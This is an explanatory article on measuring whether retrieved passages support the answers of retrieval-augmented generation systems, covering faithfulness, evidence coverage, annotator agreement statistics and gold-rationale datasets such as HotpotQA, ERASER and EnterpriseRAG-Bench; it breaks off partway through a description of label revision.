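# Measuring whether retrieved evidence supports a generated answer

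## Background: the question, the passages, the answer and what support means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model is given retrieved text to use when it answers a question. A program first splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it and returns the top few. The language model, called the generator, then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer, often with citations to the passages. The generator can also draw on what it learned in training, so a sentence in the answer may come from a passage or from its training, or it may be made up.

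Chat products now use a more complex version of this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In these products the model writes its own search queries, typically two to four for a prompt that needs searching, and often rewrites them after seeing the first results. ChatGPT collected about 43 web pages per prompt on average. Searching did not always improve the answer. The researchers also sent 1,000 prompts to each company's model, then repeated the prompts that had triggered a search with search switched off. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

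Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which joins a model's trained memory to a searchable store of text. They listed tracing the source of a model's output among the open problems. The vocabulary for checking answers against sources came from research on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if the source document did not support every part of it, whether the summary had misstated the document or added something that was not in it. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of this unsupported material was true.

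### Why anyone measures support

Readers can use a citation to check a claim only if they open it, and few do. Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 and found that about 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a source it cited. The study counted only the first three cited links, so the true figure may be slightly higher. Checking was more common but still unusual in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), which paid participants to put their own questions to a chatbot and rate the replies. They checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%). *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and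 Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) told 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even then, the rates of hovering over or clicking a reference stayed below 25% on every system, though the sample is too small to estimate the exact rate well.

Citations raise users' trust even when they are irrelevant or broken. When Ding and colleagues attached randomly chosen web pages to some answers, participants trusted those answers more than answers with no citations, though less than answers with relevant ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomized experiment with 4,927 US participants and found that references increased trust by the same amount whether their links were valid or broken. *Search Arena* (2025) reports a similar result for users' preferences between answers from models that search the web. Each supporting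 citation made users more likely to prefer an answer (a regression coefficient of 0.29), and each irrelevant citation had almost as large an effect (0.27).

Readers rely on citations without checking whether they support the claims, so someone else has to check. In the chat products that Amani and colleagues studied, upwards of 15% to 20% of the claims in search-based answers had no support in any page the search had returned.

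### Three comparisons

Before scoring anything, annotators mark the passages or sentences that are the evidence for the correct answer. This is the gold rationale. It may be merely sufficient, meaning enough to justify the answer, or exhaustive, meaning that it includes every passage that would. An evaluator can then make three comparisons:

- **Evidence coverage** compares the gold rationale with the retrieved passages. It is the share of the gold rationale that the retriever found.
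- **Faithfulness** compares the answer with the retrieved passages. It is the share of the answer's claims that the passages support, where a claim is one factual statement small enough to judge by itself, and support means that a passage states or directly implies it.
- **Completeness** compares the answer with the facts a good answer needs. It is the share of those facts that the answer contains.

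Papers use different names for these quantities, and sometimes the same name for different quantities. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) calls evidence coverage "claim recall" and completeness "recall". *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) uses "completeness" for the share of questions for which the retriever found every piece of gold evidence. It also reports Recall@k, which gives full credit for a question if at least one gold piece appears among the top k results. A retriever that finds one of three gold sentences scores 1 on Recall@k, 0 on that paper's completeness measure, and 1/3 on evidence coverage as defined here.

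Faithfulness takes the most work to score, because answers are not written as lists of claims. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) describe the usual three-step procedure in *Listen to the Context*. First, a language model breaks the answer into separate claims. The evaluator then collects the evidence, which for faithfulness is the set of passages the generator was given. Finally, a judge, in their case another language model, decides whether that evidence supports each claim. The score is the percentage of supported claims.

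An evaluator who accepts any retrieved passage as evidence finds more claims supported than one who accepts only the passage cited beside the claim. Amani and colleagues found that the adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the product and the setting. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Those claims are faithful to the retrieved text, but a reader who follows the answer's links will not find the evidence for them.

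None of the three comparisons establishes reliance, that is, whether a passage influenced what the model wrote or merely happens to agree with it.

### Support and truth

Judging support means assessing only how a claim relates to a passage, separately from whether the claim is true. Supported claims can be true or false, and so can unsupported ones.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The passage is right and the answer reports it correctly. | The passage is wrong or out of date and the answer repeats it. |
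| **Unsupported** | The model adds a correct fact from memory. | The model misreads a passage or makes something up. |

An answer can therefore be entirely correct while its citations fail to support it, a gap that *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) describes as especially acute for long answers. Thulke and colleagues measured this gap by running the same check twice on each claim in answers to climate questions, first against the passages the generator had seen and then against the results of a new search of the whole document collection. For ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate science, the passages supported 30% of claims and the wider collection supported 61%, so about half the claims that the collection could support had no support in the passages the model had seen. For the more general Llama 3.1, the figures were 67% and 72%. The figures for the wider collection understate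 how many claims were true, because the search sometimes missed evidence and the collection was incomplete.

Researchers disagree about whether factual correctness or faithfulness to the retrieved passages matters more. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination just because the retriever missed its source, and that catching false claims is more critical. Thulke and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters more, because models are prone to error on rare facts and a reader can verify an answer if all its claims come from the passages.

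Whether an unsupported claim is likely to be true depends largely on the question. If the question is about a company's internal files or yesterday's news, the model's memory is of little use, and an unsupported claim is close to a guess. If it is about a well-known subject, the claim may well be right. On average, supported claims are more factually accurate. In Amani and colleagues' data, claims supported by the adjacent citation had a factuality score of 3.47 on ChatGPT, and ungrounded claims scored 2.84.

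Judging support also requires only the claim and the passages, whereas judging truth requires a search for evidence. When Fadeeva and colleagues had a model with web search label claims as true, false or unverifiable, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people had to check all the claims with those two labels by hand.

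### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented. Someone asks when the Calder Street footbridge opened, who designed it and why the city closed it. The gold rationale is three sentences, each with one needed fact:

1. The footbridge opened in 1962.
2. Ruth Amsel designed it.
3. The city closed it after inspectors found corroded cables.

The retriever returns five passages. The first contains the opening date and the fourth contains the reason for the closure. The other three are about the street and other bridges, and no passage mentions the designer.

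The generator writes an answer with four claims. It gives the opening date and the reason for the closure, both of which are in the passages. It names Ruth Amsel as the designer, which is true and comes from the model's training. It adds that the footbridge was the longest in the city, which is false and appears in none of the passages.

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 2 of 3 gold sentences retrieved | 0.67 |
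| Faithfulness | 2 of 4 claims supported by the passages | 0.50 |
| Completeness | 3 of 3 needed facts in the answer | 1.00 |
| Factual accuracy | 3 of 4 claims true | 0.75 |

A formula that Fadeeva and colleagues use for probabilities also gives factual accuracy from the supported and unsupported claims. Half of the claims are supported, and all of those are true. The other half are unsupported, and half of those are true. Factual accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

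Ru and colleagues call the share of claims that are correct but absent from the passages "self-knowledge", and the share that are incorrect and absent "hallucination". Each is 1/4 here, and together they cover all the unsupported claims, so faithfulness is 1/2.

### What a developer would fix

Evidence coverage is 2/3 because the retriever missed the sentence about the designer, and changing the generator won't add that sentence to the passages. The easiest thing to try is returning more passages. When Ru and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 20 in their tests, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%. However, the share of incorrect claims that the generator picked up from the passages also rose, from 34.0% to 35.4%.

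The faithfulness score of 2/4 is only partly due to the generator. One of the two unsupported claims, the designer's name, would have been supported if the retriever had found the right passage. The other, about the longest footbridge, is the generator's error, and the natural remedy is to instruct it to write only what the passages state. A low faithfulness score is hard to interpret when the evidence was weak, so the debugging tool in *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) checks for retrieval failures before faithfulness failures.

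The answer scores 3/3 for completeness and needs no repair, but the score overstates the system's performance. The model supplied the third fact from memory, and on a question it had not seen in training, the same retrieval failure would have left that answer missing a fact. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* addresses this by reporting accuracy separately for questions where the retriever missed some of the gold evidence, because a correct answer there cannot be credited to complete evidence in the prompt.

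A factual accuracy of 3/4 shows that the answer contains a false claim, but not where the claim came from. Here no passage contains it, so the stricter instruction should remove it. If a passage had contained it, the developer would need to correct or replace the document, and a generator that followed the passages more closely would only repeat the mistake more reliably.

The two repairs affect the scores differently. The table assumes that each works perfectly and that the answer otherwise stays the same.

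| | Evidence coverage | Faithfulness | Completeness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2/3 | 2/4 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Retriever finds the missing sentence | 3/3 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Generator keeps to the passages | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Both | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

A developer who measured only faithfulness would choose the stricter instruction, see a perfect score, and lose the designer's name. In practice, better retrieval tends to help the generator more than the table suggests. Ru and colleagues compared a keyword retriever with a neural one across ten subject areas, using GPT-4 to write the answers in both cases. The neural retriever raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. With more of the evidence retrieved, the model drew less on memory (self-knowledge fell from 3.4% of claims to 1.4%) and invented less (hallucination fell from 8.7% to 5.7%).

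*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two rules for choosing a repair from the scores. It recommends better re-ranking when retrieval recall is high and faithfulness is low, and suggests that evidence is missing when faithfulness is high but the answer is unhelpful. The second rule fits the third row of the table, but the first fits only some cases. Murugaraj and colleagues use re-ranking only when the retrieved passages are full of irrelevant text, and change the prompt when the generator neglected good evidence. In their test on 100 synthetic questions, irrelevant text accounted for seven failures under keyword retrieval and none under the other two retrievers, whose failures needed broader retrieval or a different prompt. The test was small, and one modest model, Mistral-7B, both wrote and graded the answers. Still, choosing between re-ranking and changing the prompt requires reading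 the passages, since the scores can look the same.

### Cohen's kappa: do two judges agree?

All of these scores depend on someone deciding whether a passage supports a claim. The usual test of these decisions is to have two judges label the same claim–passage pairs and count how often they agree. Suppose they label 100 pairs as follows.

| | Judge B: supported | Judge B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
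| **Judge A: supported** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Judge A: unsupported** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.85. But both judges say "supported" most of the time, and two people who did that without reading anything would also agree often. If the labels were independent, both would say "supported" on 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of pairs and both would say "unsupported" on 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.78. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

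kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The low value here reflects a real weakness, because the judges' main task is to find unsupported claims and they do it poorly. At least one judge saw a problem in 20 of the pairs, but the two agreed on only 5 of those.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the judges had agreed on 45 supported and 40 unsupported pairs, with the same 10 and 5 in dispute, raw agreement would still be 0.85, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70. *InsightRAG* (2026), which presents a system for writing scientific surveys, reports similar figures from comparing an automatic judge with human auditors on 24 pairs of claims and citations. They agreed on 20 pairs, or 83.3%, and kappa was 0.655, which implies chance agreement of about 0.52. The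 automatic judge was more lenient in all four disagreements. Kappa does not measure the direction of disagreements, so they are worth examining too. With only 24 pairs, changing one label would move raw agreement by about four percentage points.

A raw agreement percentage is hard to interpret alone because some agreement is expected by chance. Amani and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.86 if the judge and the annotators had each labelled half of the sample "supported", but only 0.61 if they had each labelled nine tenths of it "supported".

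### Kendall's tau: do two methods rank systems alike?

Often the aim is to find out which of several systems is best, and an evaluator wants to know whether a cheap scoring method puts them in the same order as an expensive one. Kendall's tau measures this by going through the systems two at a time. Suppose human judges rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and an automatic judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one, B against C. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

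tau = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. With only four systems and no ties, one swapped pair lowers tau by a third of a point, so tau is coarse when there are only a few systems. It also doesn't account for margins, so swapping B and C lowers it by the same amount whether they were nearly level or far apart.

A judge can have a high tau and a low kappa. If an automatic judge marked half of the unsupported claims in every system's answers as supported, it would miss many individual errors and inflate every faithfulness score, but it would still rank the systems correctly, so tau would be 1. That judge would be good enough for choosing among the four systems, but not for warning a reader that a particular sentence lacks support.

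## ERASER and HotpotQA: marking the gold rationale

An evaluator can compute evidence coverage only after someone has marked the gold rationale. In HotpotQA, a widely used collection of questions about pairs of Wikipedia articles, annotators marked the sentences that answer each question. ERASER, also widely used, put seven datasets with human-marked evidence, from film reviews to medical trials, into one format.

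### HotpotQA: sentences from two articles

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions for *HotpotQA* from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. In about three quarters of cases, one paragraph linked to the other article, and in the rest the articles were about similar things, such as two basketball players. The worker wrote a question that needed both paragraphs, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that determine it, called "supporting facts".

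One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs have eight sentences in total, and the worker marked five. One of the five contains only the fact that Mother Love Bone was an American rock band formed in Seattle in 1987, which the question arguably doesn't need.

The marked sentences usually contain enough information to answer the question. Yang and colleagues' own model scored 58.28 out of 100 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones when given ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant, and 66.98 when given only the marked sentences.

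Researchers still use these labels to separate missing evidence from bad reasoning. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested a system that chooses which paragraphs to read. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the system, running on the model Haiku 4.5, gave 457 answers that did not exactly match the reference. For 171 of these, it had skipped at least one labelled paragraph. For the other 286, it had read every labelled paragraph, so either its reasoning was wrong or its answer was only worded differently from the reference.

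### ERASER: seven datasets in one format

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered datasets in which people had marked the text that supports a label or an answer. The datasets differ a good deal in what the annotators saw and in the length of the passages they marked.

| Dataset | What annotators saw | What they marked | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | A full article on a medical trial | Text supporting the reported effect of a treatment | Span, about 39 tokens |
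| BoolQ | Wikipedia text and a yes/no question | The passage that answers it | Passage, about 110 tokens |
| Movie Reviews | A positive or negative film review | Phrases that support the verdict | Span, about 8 tokens |
| FEVER | A factual claim and source texts | Sentences that support or refute the claim | Sentence |
| MultiRC | A short text and a question | The sentences needed to answer it | Sentence |
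| CoS-E | A multiple-choice common-sense question with its answer | Words in the question that justify the answer | Word |
| e-SNLI | Two sentences and the logical relation between them | Words that show the relation | Word |

A token is a word or punctuation mark, and a span is an unbroken run of tokens.

The e-SNLI instructions required annotators to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if it implied the second, and at least one word in each if the two contradicted each other. DeYoung's team hired people to mark additional evidence in the Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ datasets. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, point out that the team described these annotators but did not publish the detailed instructions given to them.

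### Sufficient and exhaustive rationales

An annotator can reasonably stop after finding one sentence that answers the question, which leaves a rationale that is sufficient but not exhaustive. Exhaustive rationales, which DeYoung and colleagues call "comprehensive", take longer to mark because the annotator has to read everything.

The difference matters when an evaluator computes evidence coverage, usually called recall. Suppose two documents give the year in which a footbridge opened, and the annotator marked only the first. A retriever that returns only the second has found good evidence, but its recall is 0. Its precision, the share of what it returned that is marked, also falls because the second document counts as irrelevant. HotpotQA can have this problem in its harder setting, where a system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The worker saw only two of those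 paragraphs, and a third article may well contain the same fact. As *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) notes, retrieving the complete official set of evidence does not test whether the annotators marked all the evidence that would suffice.

For this reason, DeYoung's team collected extra, exhaustive marks for all the test reviews in Movie Reviews and for part of BoolQ and Evidence Inference. They treated the other four datasets as more or less exhaustive already. In Evidence Inference, annotators had marked about 1.3 pieces of evidence per question in the original validation data, compared with about 5 in the exhaustive set. The exhaustive set covers fewer articles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the original marks include only about a quarter of the supporting evidence. In Movie Reviews, the marked share of the text rose from 7.45% to 19.10%.

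Exhaustive marking is expensive. Medical professionals spent an average of 31 minutes on each trial article, at a cost of about $13, and the team covered only 125 articles.

It also creates the opposite problem in retriever evaluation. If the annotator marks both documents that give the footbridge's opening year, a retriever that returns only one of them gives the generator everything it needs but gets a recall of 1/2. One solution is to count facts instead of passages. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026), which evaluates retrieval from long conversations, lists the pieces of evidence that each question requires and attaches acceptable alternatives to each. A message on the same topic qualifies as an alternative only if it establishes the same claim by itself.

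Another approach is to ask directly whether the retrieved text is enough. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) scores a set of retrieved records as sufficient if a careful reader could work out the reference answer from the question and those records alone, whether or not they are the marked ones. It reports this score separately from recall. The drawback is that someone has to judge every new set of results, whereas an evaluator can reuse marked evidence for any number of systems.

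Annotators can also grade the evidence. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) introduced ArchEHR-QA, a set of 134 cases that pair patients' questions about their time in hospital with clinical notes containing the evidence. Experts labelled each sentence of the notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant, according to *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025). With these labels, an evaluator can require the essential sentences without penalising a system for returning supplementary ones. The task's 2026 edition has 167 cases, and systems must return the minimal set of supporting sentences, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026).

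Evaluators can also test the marks themselves. *CoverSynth* (2026) gives a reader only the gold evidence and records how often the reader answers correctly, which measures sufficiency. It then removes one piece at a time and records how often the answer becomes wrong, which measures necessity. If two marked passages contain the same fact, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so good marks can still get a low necessity score.

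### Scoring the overlap

A system rarely picks exactly the same evidence words as the annotator, so ERASER gives credit for overlap in two ways. Suppose the gold span has 8 tokens, the predicted span has 10, and they share 7.

**Intersection over union** is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either span:

7 / (8 + 10 − 7) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

ERASER counts a predicted span as a match if this value is above 0.5, so this span matches. The evaluator then computes precision and recall from the matches and combines them into an F1 score, which is low if either is low.

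**Token F1** skips the threshold and counts tokens directly:

- precision = 7/10 = 0.70
- recall = 7/8 = 0.875
- F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 0.875 / (0.70 + 0.875) ≈ 0.78

Both scores depend on whether the system and the annotators select whole sentences or shorter spans. If a system returns a 20-token sentence that contains all 8 gold tokens, its token recall is perfect, but its intersection over union is 8/20 = 0.40 and the prediction fails. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, a model that could select only whole sentences had an intersection-over-union F1 of 0.835 on FEVER, where the gold rationales are sentences, and 0.075 on Movie Reviews, where they are short phrases. The difference in rationale length probably explains part of this gap.

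HotpotQA avoids partial overlap by comparing sets of sentences. Supporting-fact precision is the share of the system's chosen sentences that the worker had marked, recall is the share of the marked sentences that the system chose, and F1 combines the two. In the Malfunkshun example, a system that chose every marked sentence except the one about Seattle would have a precision of 4/4, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89, losing points for leaving out a sentence it may not have needed.

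Yang and colleagues also define a joint score for the answer and the evidence:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Answer precision and recall compare the words of the system's answer with those of the correct one. If the system in the example answered "Malfunkshun", both would be 1 and joint F1 would stay at 0.89. If it added one wrong word, answer precision and joint precision would both be 0.5, joint recall would be 0.8, and joint F1 would fall to 0.62.

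Because the joint score uses multiplication, a good answer cannot make up for bad evidence, or the reverse. On the test questions that came with ten paragraphs, Yang and colleagues' model scored 58.99 for answers, 66.62 for supporting facts and only 41.37 jointly. When it had to search Wikipedia, the joint score fell to 17.85. Even a high joint score would not show that the model relied on the evidence. ERASER tests this separately by deleting the evidence and measuring how the prediction changes.

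### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa for six of the seven datasets and describe the agreement as substantial or better.

| Dataset | Kappa | Documents | Marks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 24 | ERASER team against existing marks |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 9,807 | Three annotators against their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 99 | ERASER team against existing marks |
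| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 96 | Two hired annotators against their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 100 | ERASER team against existing marks |
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 199 | Three hired annotators against their majority |

There is no figure for Evidence Inference, because only one medical professional marked each article.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The highest is based on only 24 documents. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the ERASER team did the second round of marking. They knew what the benchmark needed, so they may have agreed with the existing marks more than two ordinary annotators would agree with each other.

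For the other three datasets, the team compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator's own vote, which raises agreement. If only two of three people mark a word, two of the three agree with the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees. With two annotators, if a majority means both, each person has necessarily marked everything in the majority version. That would explain why recall on Movie Reviews is 0.989 while precision is only 0.693.

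Working conditions may have contributed to BoolQ's low kappa. Its annotators read documents of 800 to 1,500 tokens and spent an average of 21 minutes on each for $1.50. The team had not expected the task to take so long and says the low pay rate was unintended.

Yang and colleagues checked HotpotQA on a larger scale, asking at least three more workers to answer each of 1,000 questions and mark the evidence. They compared the original worker's responses with the closest match from the new workers. The F1 for answers was 91.40, but the answer and the full set of marked sentences both matched exactly on only 52.30% of questions. Workers agreed less about the evidence than about the answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because choosing evidence is more subjective.

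### How instructions and annotators change the marks

Chiang and Lee tested how much the marks depend on the instructions annotators receive. They took 100 common-sense questions from CoS-E and 100 film-review sentences from SST-2, and wrote seven versions of the instructions. Under each version, three Mechanical Turk workers marked the important words in each question or sentence. The workers always saw the correct answer. The table gives the share of words they marked under four of the versions.

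| Instruction | Film reviews | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal would make you less confident | 21% | 20% |
| Mark words that are critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% |
| Mark words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark parts that support the answer, with examples showing whole phrases | 45% | 38% |

Workers marked roughly twice as much under the last instruction as under the first. Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" lowered the share they marked for film reviews and raised it for common-sense questions, so a project can't assume that similar wordings will give similar results. On film reviews, the removal instruction also produced the best agreement between workers, and examples did not improve it. Most of these patterns in agreement disappeared on the common-sense questions.

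The choice of instruction also changed which method scored best. Chiang and Lee used the film-review marks to score several methods for estimating which words a model relies on. Integrated Gradients came first, with an agreement of 0.47, when the workers had followed the removal instruction. Against the marks made with whole-phrase examples, it scored 0.34 and fell behind two other methods, whose scores hardly changed.

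Selecting workers made a difference too. Among workers whose past clients had approved more than 80% of their tasks, about 17% of the submissions for common-sense questions had no words marked, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject these. Among workers with more than 95% approval, the figure was 1.7%. Some of these better-rated workers still marked words at random or marked only the first word, and Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand after a trial task.

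These experiments used single words in short texts, and annotators who mark whole sentences have less room to disagree. Still, a low overlap score may mean only that the system and the annotators selected different amounts of text, and a reader needs the annotation instructions to know whether it does. Another way to get reliable marks is to use annotators who know the material. *PeerQA* (2025) took questions from peer reviews of scientific papers and had the papers' authors annotate the answers.

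### Language models that propose the evidence

Recent projects use language models to reduce how much annotators have to read. For *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) needed evidence for 3,099 questions from 26,000 pages of reports, manuals and slides, too many for people to check every page against every question. A model that reads page images first picked out candidate pages. Annotators then judged which were relevant and drew boxes around the supporting content. The whole project took 12,000 hours of human work.

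The rationale is meant to be exhaustive, so the team deliberately chose a model that proposed too many pages, because people can reject an irrelevant page but can't mark one they never see. In a test on 697 pairs of questions and pages, the model found 98% of the relevant pages, though only 32% of the pages it proposed were relevant. A more precise alternative was right 81% of the time but missed 22% of the relevant pages.

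Annotators who boxed evidence on the same page generally agreed on the content but not on how much of its surroundings to include. Their boxes had an average intersection over union of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.60. Loison and colleagues therefore score a system against whichever annotator it matches best, but the two models they tested still reached only 0.089 and 0.065.

Models can also mark the text themselves. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, asked people and models to highlight the smallest piece of text that supports a claim, using 186 claims in Czech and Slovak. Two human annotators' highlights overlapped with a token F1 of only 48 out of 100. The best models scored 55 and 56 against one of the two sets of human highlights. These scores overstate the models' performance because they leave out cases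 where the models failed to copy the text word for word. The worst model produced unusable output for 61.8% of the claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026) reduces copying errors by numbering the sentences and having models return the numbers. There too, most disagreements were about how much context to include.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found only moderate agreement between models and people, and suggests that models mark the text first and people correct it. But people may accept whatever the model proposes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Without help, the annotators' majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, and they worked no faster.

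Using the assisted labels as the gold standard raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although its output was the same. Identifying themes is more subjective than identifying evidence, so the effect on gold rationales may be smaller. But if annotators start from one model's marks, that model, and perhaps others like it, will probably score too high.

Annotators can avoid much of this by making their own first judgement before they see the model's labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying attributes of speakers from what they say, used this order, and in several cases the model had found examples that people had overlooked. The same order would suit exhaustive rationales, where people usually err by missing a passage. Annotators would mark the evidence unaided, then check the model's list for anything they had missed. The project could keep both versions to see how much the suggestions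 had changed the marks.

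## EnterpriseRAG-Bench: comparing retrieved passages with gold evidence that may be incomplete

EnterpriseRAG-Bench tests question answering over 511,962 company documents. Annotators can't read them all for every question, as they can when marking evidence in a single film review. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) accept that their gold labels will have gaps and describe a procedure for revising them. Most of the team works at Onyx, which sells a system of the kind the benchmark tests.

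### The documents, questions and gold labels

Language models wrote all the documents, which belong to a fictional technology company called Redwood Inference. More than half are Slack threads and almost a quarter are emails. The rest include support tickets, sales records, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. To imitate a real archive, the team moved 8% of the documents to the wrong folders and added near-copies with some facts changed.

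The benchmark has 500 questions of ten types.

| Type | Questions | Gold documents per question | What the question requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 175 | 1 | Finding one document |
| Semantic | 125 | 1 | Finding a document that uses different words |
| Reasoning within a document | 40 | 1 | Combining distant parts of a long document |
| Project | 40 | 2–9 | Combining documents about one project |
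| Constrained | 30 | 1–2 | Ruling out similar documents that fail a condition |
| Conflicting information | 20 | 2 | Working out which document is up to date |
| Completeness | 20 | 2–10 | Finding every relevant document |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 1 | Finding informal documents in unlikely places |
| High level | 10 | None listed | Drawing on knowledge from across the company |
| Information not found | 20 | None | Recognising that the answer is absent |

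For the single-document types, a language model reads one document, writes a question about it and a gold answer, then splits the answer into separate facts. That document becomes the gold document. For project questions, a model reads several documents before writing the question, and a later step keeps only the smallest set needed to answer it. For completeness questions, a model starts with the question and then writes 4 to 10 documents, spreading the facts so that no single document contains the whole answer.

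Some questions also have "anti-hallucination facts", which describe mistakes the answer must not make, such as repeating an outdated figure from a superseded document.

Gold labels made this way are sufficient but not necessarily exhaustive, because another of the half-million documents may contain the same answer. Sun's team looked for such cases before release by running three search systems on the questions: BM25, which matches keywords; vector search, which compares numerical representations of meaning; and the "Bash agent", a language model that explores the files with command-line tools. The team discarded a question if model judges found that its gold labels needed to change in light of the retrieved documents.

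### Four measures and a combined score

The benchmark scores each system on four measures:

- **Correctness** is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the answer broadly agrees with the gold answer. Extra detail is fine, but a factual conflict or a wrong quantity is not.
- **Completeness** is the share of the gold answer's facts that the answer states or implies.
- **Document recall** is the share of the gold documents that the system retrieved, which is evidence coverage with whole documents as the unit.
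- **Invalid extra documents** is the number of retrieved documents that are neither gold nor relevant in the judges' view.

The leaderboard uses only correctness and completeness. An answer's score is its completeness percentage if it is correct and zero otherwise. For example, an answer containing four of the gold answer's five facts scores 80 if the judge finds it correct, but 0 if it also contains an error serious enough to make it incorrect.

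Under this scoring, a system that is sure of four facts and guesses the fifth will score 100 if the guess is right and 0 if the guess is wrong and the judge counts it as a conflict. Leaving out the guess would score 80, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than an 80% chance of being right.

Sun and colleagues tested the three search systems with the same model, GPT-5.4, writing and grading all the answers.

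| System | Correctness | Completeness | Document recall | Invalid extra documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% | 9.0 |
| Vector search | 51.4% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 9.3 |
| Bash agent | 60.6% | 61.1% | 55.8% | 2.0 |

Keyword search did best on correctness and recall. It beat vector search even on the semantic questions, which were meant to be hard for keyword search (44.8% correct against 32.8%). The agent gave the most complete answers and retrieved far fewer irrelevant documents, but it took up to ten minutes per question.

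Vector search answered 51.4% of questions correctly, although its document recall was only 46.0%. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions, since 30 questions have no gold documents. Sun and colleagues also note that documents outside the gold set may contain some of the same facts.

### How the pipeline revises gold labels

When a system retrieves documents that differ from the gold set, the scoring pipeline can check whether the labels need to change:

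1. It pools the gold documents with the ones the system retrieved.
2. Three language-model judges each label every document in the pool as required, valid (relevant but not necessary) or invalid.
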